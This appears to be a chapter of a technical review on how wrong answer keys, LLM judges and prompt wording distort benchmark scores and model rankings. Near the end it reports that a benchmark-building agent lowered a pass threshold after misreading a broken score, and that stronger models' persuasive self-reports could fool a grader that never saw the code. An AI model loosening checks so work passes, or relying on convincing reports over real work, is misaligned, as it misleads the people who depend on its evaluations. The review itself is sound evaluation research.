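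Finding omissions in an answer requires a list of what it should contain. Cheng and colleagues use one in FACTS Multimodal, a benchmark of questions about images. People listed the essential facts for each question, and a judge decides separately whether an answer covers them and whether it contradicts anything known. One answer about a mural covered all four essential facts but failed because it said the artist's black signature was white.

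The two verdicts can rank models differently. Gemini 2.5 Pro covered the essential facts in 67.7% of its answers, compared with 59.9% for GPT-5, but GPT-5 avoided contradictions more often (64.7% versus 58.8%). Gemini did both in 46.9% of its answers and GPT-5 in 44.1%. The coverage judge also makes many mistakes. People found that about 35% of the answers it marked as incomplete were complete enough.

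In *GroUSE*, Muller, Loison and colleagues (2024) built 144 small tests to check whether judges detect such failures. Each test slightly changes a question's sources or answer, for example by dropping a relevant fact or attaching the wrong citation to a true one. They ran the tests on two popular scoring tools, RAGAS and DeepEval, with GPT-4 as the judge. Both tools define faithfulness as the share of an answer's statements that the sources support, but their results differed significantly because their prompts are worded differently.

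In some of the tests, the source contains absurd information, and the judge has to give full marks to an answer that repeats it, because the task is to report what the source contains. This rule is right for a test of faithfulness, but it doesn't protect against a bad or outdated source, such as Divigel's 2025 label. A scorer that checks claims against the open web instead has to decide which of several conflicting pages to trust.

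### Rewording the judge's prompt

Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured how much a judge's verdict depends on the wording of its instructions. They took prompts for several kinds of judging, reworded each one four times, and ran all five versions on five models, measuring agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two sets of ratings.

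| Ratings compared | Average Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|
| The same prompt run five times | 0.89 |
| People given reworded instructions, across several tasks | 0.80 |
| Reworded prompts: is the answer supported by the evidence? | 0.69 |
| Reworded prompts: does it match the reference answer? | 0.47 |
| Reworded prompts: how good is an open-ended answer? | 0.28 |

Checking support was the steadiest of the judging tasks, probably because the judge has specific text to compare. But steadiness varied greatly by model. Kimi K2.5's verdicts on support hardly changed with the wording (0.90), while GPT-4o's often did (0.55). In some experiments, rewording changed which of two models scored higher.

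Some of the rewordings may have changed the task slightly. For example, one prompt asks whether a response is "understandable", and its rewording asks whether it is "clear and easy to comprehend", which is a higher standard. People who compared the prompts rated their equivalence at 76 out of 100 on average. But people given the same reworded instructions still agreed with one another more than most of the judges did.

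Subasic and colleagues recommend combining verdicts from several wordings. Doing this for every answer costs about five times as much as using one prompt. A selective version costs about twice as much and keeps 86% of the full method's robustness. Like other kinds of voting, both versions leave consistent mistakes in place, so a builder still needs human-labelled answers to find out how many unsupported claims get through.

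## How wrong answer keys affect scores and rankings

The effect of wrong answer keys on a benchmark's results depends on how many keys are wrong and how often each model gives the wrong answers that those keys list as correct.

### Correcting a score

Let *K* be the key error rate, *t* the share of sound items that a model answers correctly (its true accuracy), and *p* the share of bad items on which it gets credit. Then

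observed score = (1 − *K*) × *t* + *K* × *p*

and solving for the true accuracy gives

*t* = (observed score − *K* × *p*) / (1 − *K*)

A benchmark of 1,000 four-option items with a *K* of 7.5% has 75 bad items. Reviewers found this rate both in BenchMaker's items and in Majurski and Matuszek's textbook questions. If a model matches the key on those 75 items as often as a guess would, *p* is 25%. A model with an observed score of 85% then has a true accuracy of (0.85 − 0.01875) / 0.925 = 89.9%, and a model with an observed score of 80% has a true accuracy of 84.5%. The real gap between them is 5.4 points instead of 5.

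The 25% is a guess at how often models match the wrong key on faulty items. If they know the right answers to those items and never match a wrong key, *p* is 0 and the true accuracies are 91.9% and 86.5%.

### Whether a lead is significant

In the BenchMaker paper, Yuan and colleagues use this formula to ask whether the higher-scoring model is really better. They assume that both models have the same *p*. The bad items then add the same amount to both scores, which disappears in the subtraction, and the true gap is the observed gap divided by (1 − *K*). The uncertainty in the gap grows by the same factor. The ratio of the two, the *z*-score, therefore doesn't contain *K* at all. For observed scores *a* and *b* on *N* items,

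*z* = (*a* − *b*) × √*N* / √[*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*)]

If two models score 85% and 80% on 1,000 items, the *z* statistic for the difference is 2.95 whether or not some of the answer keys are wrong. Yuan and colleagues conclude that unbiased noise in a benchmark doesn't affect the statistical significance of a ranking.

That is right for a given pair of observed scores, but wrong keys still make a test less sensitive. On 1,000 sound items, the same two models would have expected scores of 89.9% and 84.5%, and *z* would be 3.6. About 660 sound items would be enough to reach a *z* of 2.95, so the 75 bad items reduce the test's sensitivity here as much as removing a third of its items would.

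The paper's last formula also contains an error. It gives the probability that the leader is truly better as 1 − Φ(*z*), where Φ(*z*) is the share of a normal distribution below *z*. For a *z* of 2.95 this is 0.0016, which would make the leader almost certainly the worse model. 1 − Φ(*z*) is a *p*-value (the term used in the paper's appendix), the chance of a lead at least this large if the two models were equally good. Φ(*z*), which is 0.998, comes closer to the probability that the order is right, but it equals that probability only if every size of difference between the models seemed equally likely before the test.

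### When one model matches more of the wrong keys

If models A and B match the wrong keys at different rates, the bad items no longer cancel:

observed gap = (1 − *K*) × true gap + *K* × (*p*ₐ − *p*ᵦ)

Suppose both models have a true accuracy of 85%, but A matches 90% of the wrong keys and B only 10%. A scores 85.4% and B scores 79.4%. The 6-point gap (0.075 × 0.8) comes entirely from the 75 bad items, but its *z*-score is 3.5, higher than in the earlier example. A longer benchmark with the same share of bad items would make the false lead look even more certain. The scores are also close to the 85% and 80% above, so a reader couldn't tell from the results table whether A is the better model or just matches more of the wrong keys.

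A model that wrote the answer key is the most obvious one to gain such an advantage, as the experiments in *Silencer* showed, but wrong keys can also affect other models unequally. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) examined the answers of 114 models to seven benchmarks. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, estimates each test-taker's ability and each item's difficulty together. More able models normally do better on an item, so Land and Bikel flagged items on which more able models did worse. In one flagged item, the answer marked correct is that women in Japan are expected to take the lead in business meetings. Of the 200 most suspicious items, 95% had a wrong label, according to a consensus of strong models.

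On such items the best models lose the most credit, so wrong keys can hide a real lead as well as create a false one. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, which predicts which of several answers people would prefer, was an exception. It agreed with 78% of the wrong labels that the method detected, compared with 38% for similar models. Its training data may have overlapped with the benchmarks, or its developers may have tuned it to them too closely. On a benchmark with 7.5% wrong keys, a 40-point difference in agreement with those keys changes the gap between two models' scores by 3 points.

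### Near the top of the scale

As a model improves, it makes fewer real errors, but the number of bad items stays the same. The table again assumes that 7.5% of items are bad and that a model matches the answer key on a quarter of them.

| True accuracy | Observed score | Share of marked errors that come from bad items |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 48.1% | 11% |
| 80% | 75.9% | 23% |
| 90% | 85.1% | 38% |
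| 95% | 89.8% | 55% |
| 99% | 93.5% | 86% |
| 100% | 94.4% | 100% |

A model whose true accuracy improves from 95% to 99% has eliminated four-fifths of its real errors, but its score rises by less than four points. A developer who studied the answers still marked wrong would mostly be reading faulty items. Any score above 92.5% on this benchmark must include credit for matching wrong keys.

When models score highly, benchmark builders often keep only the items that models still get wrong, which further raises the share of items with wrong answers in the key. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured this effect on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs that people have relabelled twice. According to one of the relabellings, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong. Of the 1,892 images that all 66 tested classifiers got wrong, 61% were mislabelled. Guo's figures imply that keeping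 only these images would retain about 21% of the mislabelled images but under 2% of the correctly labelled ones. Only 11% of the 1,892 were correctly labelled pictures of a single object, the kind of hard item a builder would want.

Choosing test items that models get wrong doesn't always raise the share of wrong labels. To build ImageNet-A, a published set of hard images, people selected clear images from those that models had failed on. One annotator who couldn't see the original labels found about 10% of them wrong, no more than in ImageNet as a whole.

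The leading models on a benchmark usually have close scores, so small distortions can change the winner. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) finds that 12 of 14 benchmarks can't separate the leader from at least one other model, even if every key is correct, because they have too few items for the size of the gaps. The top score also probably owes a little to luck, so the paper lowers it by more than a point on seven of the benchmarks. If 7.5% of items have wrong keys, a one-point lead can arise from a 13-point difference in how often two models match those keys.

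### Rankings on corrected keys

The most direct way to measure the effect of wrong answer keys is to correct them and score the same models again. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin, Choi and colleagues (2026) did this for BIRD, a human-written benchmark in which an AI agent turns a question into a database query. They corrected the faulty items in a random sample of 100 and reran 16 agents. Some agents moved by as many as nine places in the ranking. CHESS's score rose from 62% to 81%, and it moved from seventh place to first.

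Before the corrections, the 16 agents' ranking on the 100 sampled items had a rank correlation of 0.85 with their ranking on all 1,534, so the sample represented the benchmark fairly well. But the rankings on the 100 items before and after the corrections had a correlation of only 0.32. With so few agents, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.7, but even 0.7 would mean that the corrections had changed the ranking considerably.

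BIRD has far more errors than the 7.5% in the worked example. *SALUS* (2026) reports that a manual review of 200 random items found 34% to be faulty. One question asks for the account numbers of all clients who meet a condition, but the key's query returns only one account even when several qualify. An agent that answers this question correctly is marked wrong, while one that habitually returns a single row is marked right.

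A high error rate doesn't always reorder the models this much. In ImageNet-Hard, a set of difficult images, 32% of the images taken from ImageNet have no correct label among the accepted answers. When Guo scored models on those ImageNet images against corrected labels, no model in the top ten moved more than two places, and the best model's accuracy changed by about one point. BIRD and ImageNet-Hard have similar error rates, so much of the difference in reordering probably comes from how differently the models behave on the bad items, though BIRD's small corrected sample also adds some random movement.

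Flaws less serious than a wrong answer key can also change rankings. *BenchMarker*, which is unrelated to BenchMaker, compared 10 models on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks with and without the items its checks had flagged as poorly written. Removing those items moved models by up to two places, more than keeping a random sample of the same size did.

### Agreement with human-written benchmarks

Builders of generated benchmarks rarely have corrected keys to compare with, so they usually run a group of models on both their items and a trusted human-written benchmark, and report how well the results agree. Rank correlation is 1 if both benchmarks put the models in the same order. Accuracy correlation (Pearson's) is 1 if the two sets of scores, plotted against each other, fall on an upward-sloping straight line, even if one benchmark is much harder.

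| Generated from | Compared with | Rank correlation | Accuracy correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia pages, average score per model | Seven MMLU subjects | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Wikipedia pages, each model on each subject | The same subjects | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Short passages | Twelve sets of human questions | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Textbooks | Six MMLU-Pro subjects | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| No source | MMLU-Pro | 0.97 (average with two other benchmarks) | 0.97 |

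The Wikipedia results come from *YourBench*. The perfect rank correlation covers only eight models, from the weak Llama 2 7B to the much stronger Qwen2.5 72B, and is partly luck. Averaging the published scores for the seven subjects puts Qwen1 72B ahead of Qwen2.5 7B by 0.2 points on the generated questions, and Llama 3 8B ahead of Llama 2 70B by 0.4, but each average has a standard error of about one point. The paper's own column of averages doesn't match its subject scores, and using it would rank Qwen1 72B and Qwen2.5 7B in opposite orders on the two benchmarks.

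MMLU and the generated benchmark agree much less on single subjects. Qwen2.5 7B got 88% of MMLU's social science questions right but only 51% of the generated ones. In virology it did better on the generated questions, scoring 62% against 52% on MMLU.

The results for passages and textbooks are from Majurski and Matuszek. The rank correlation of 0.91 is for multiple-choice questions from a mixture of five generators. For open-ended questions from the same mixture, it fell to 0.61. The choice of generator also mattered a lot. Multiple-choice questions from Llama 4 Maverick had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the human ones, while those from the small Llama 3.2 3B had 0.25. GPT-4.1 mini's overly easy questions had a rank correlation of 0.75 but an accuracy correlation of 0.28, so a benchmark can rank models much as human questions do even when its accuracy scores match theirs only weakly.

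Llama 4 Maverick had also rewritten the human questions to make sense without their passages, which might have given the questions it wrote itself an advantage. Majurski and Matuszek tried two other models for the rewriting and report minimal differences.

### High agreement without any source

BenchMaker has the strongest accuracy correlation in the table, yet it uses no source documents. Agreement in ranking therefore can't show that a benchmark's items are grounded.

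The formula for the observed score helps to explain why. If all models match the wrong keys at the same rate, each observed score is a straight-line function of true accuracy. Apart from sampling noise, both correlations with a perfect benchmark then stay at 1 whatever the error rate, so a benchmark with half its keys wrong could still rank the models correctly.

A flawed benchmark is also more likely to agree with an established one when the tested models differ widely in strength, because a much stronger model will do better on almost any set of questions. Yuan and colleagues tested 12 models, mostly small and some already old, ranging from early 7B chat models to the far more capable Qwen-Plus. Accuracy on questions generated with a simple prompt, without any of BenchMaker's checks, had a correlation of 0.85 with accuracy on MMLU-Pro. For BenchMaker's commonsense items, the correlation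 with HellaSwag was 0.96, even though they include the question about Mark's award, which has no clear answer.

BenchMaker did worse when Yuan and colleagues tested it with several generators for *Silencer*. On average, models' accuracies on its benchmarks had a correlation of 0.79 with their accuracies on MATH, 0.68 with those on MMLU-Pro and 0.65 with those on HellaSwag. The generated benchmarks had 50 items per subtask instead of 500, and the group of tested models was different, so bias towards the generator isn't the only cause of the drop. Combining and reweighting the generators' benchmarks raised the three correlations to 0.94, 0.83 and 0.81. In mathematics, most of the gain came from mixing the generators, and the share of correct answer keys hardly changed. The better agreement therefore came mostly from errors that favoured different models cancelling out.

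A human-written benchmark isn't always a good standard for judging generated ones. A generated benchmark that agreed perfectly with the original BIRD would reproduce its faulty ranking.

### Benchmark Factory

Sometimes there is no human-written benchmark for comparison, such as when a company wants to test coding agents on its own private code. *Benchmark Factory* (Shahidi, Poon and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta handles this. An agent writes a query that selects tasks from code changes the company has already merged. Models of known relative strength attempt the tasks, and GPT-5.5 scores each attempt from 0 to 100 by comparing it with the merged change. An attempt passes if its score is above a set threshold.

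The agent then checks the pass rates against conditions that need no human labels for individual tasks, which the paper calls anchors. For most of the benchmarks, two applied:

- Every model in a higher tier must beat every model in a lower tier by at least five points. The usual tiers were Claude Opus 4.7, then Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, then Opus 4.5.
- Every model must pass between 10% and 85% of the tasks, so that the benchmark is neither too hard nor too easy.

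If a condition fails, the agent looks for the cause and revises the benchmark, changing the query first and the pass threshold last. For one group of developers, Opus 4.7 passed 70% of the tasks and Sonnet 4.6 passed 68%, which was too close together. The agent rewrote the query to select larger code changes, and the pass rates became 67% for Opus and 59% for Sonnet. A person reviews every benchmark before the company accepts it.

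This procedure could easily be circular, because the agent revises each benchmark until the models rank as expected. Shahidi and colleagues therefore tested the five finished benchmarks on comparisons not used to build them. GPT-5.5 passed 65.8% of new tasks and GPT-5.4 passed 60.5%. Opus 4.7 passed 60.6% with high reasoning effort and 54.4% with low effort. Both differences are statistically significant and in the expected direction. GPT-5.5 was also the grader, so it may have scored its own answers too high, but that can't explain the difference between the two Opus settings.

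They also checked whether the conditions would reject benchmarks they had broken on purpose. One consisted of trivial code changes, and the models passed 91% to 95% of its tasks, more than the second condition allowed. Another used a grader that read only the agent's description of its work and never saw the code. The grader's average scores put every pair of models from different tiers in the right order. This benchmark failed only because the grader passed 90% to 96% of the attempts, and it would have met the conditions with a pass threshold of 94 instead of the original. Stronger models evidently wrote more convincing reports as well as better code, so the expected order appeared without any check of the code.

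Shahidi and colleagues call the conditions "necessary, not sufficient" for a valid benchmark. Three engineers reviewed 30 tasks from the accepted benchmarks, one engineer per task, and rated 15 good, 9 acceptable and 6 poor. Of 58 grading verdicts, 40 were correct, 13 were arguable and 5 were wrong. In all five wrong verdicts, the grader failed an attempt for omitting a detail that appeared in the merged change but not in the task description. Faults like these can lower every model's pass rate by a similar amount. The models' ranking then stays the same, and the conditions can't detect the faults.

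The expected order of models can be wrong too. During development, Sonnet 4.6 did at least as well as Opus 4.6, although the researchers had placed it in a lower tier. Three graders and a check that ran the code agreed with this result, so the researchers put the two models in the same tier instead of changing the tasks. In another case, Opus 4.5 scored 0% because someone had entered its name incorrectly. The agent took the score as a sign of low ability and lowered the pass threshold from 80 to 60, and the researchers later had to withdraw their approval of the resulting benchmark.
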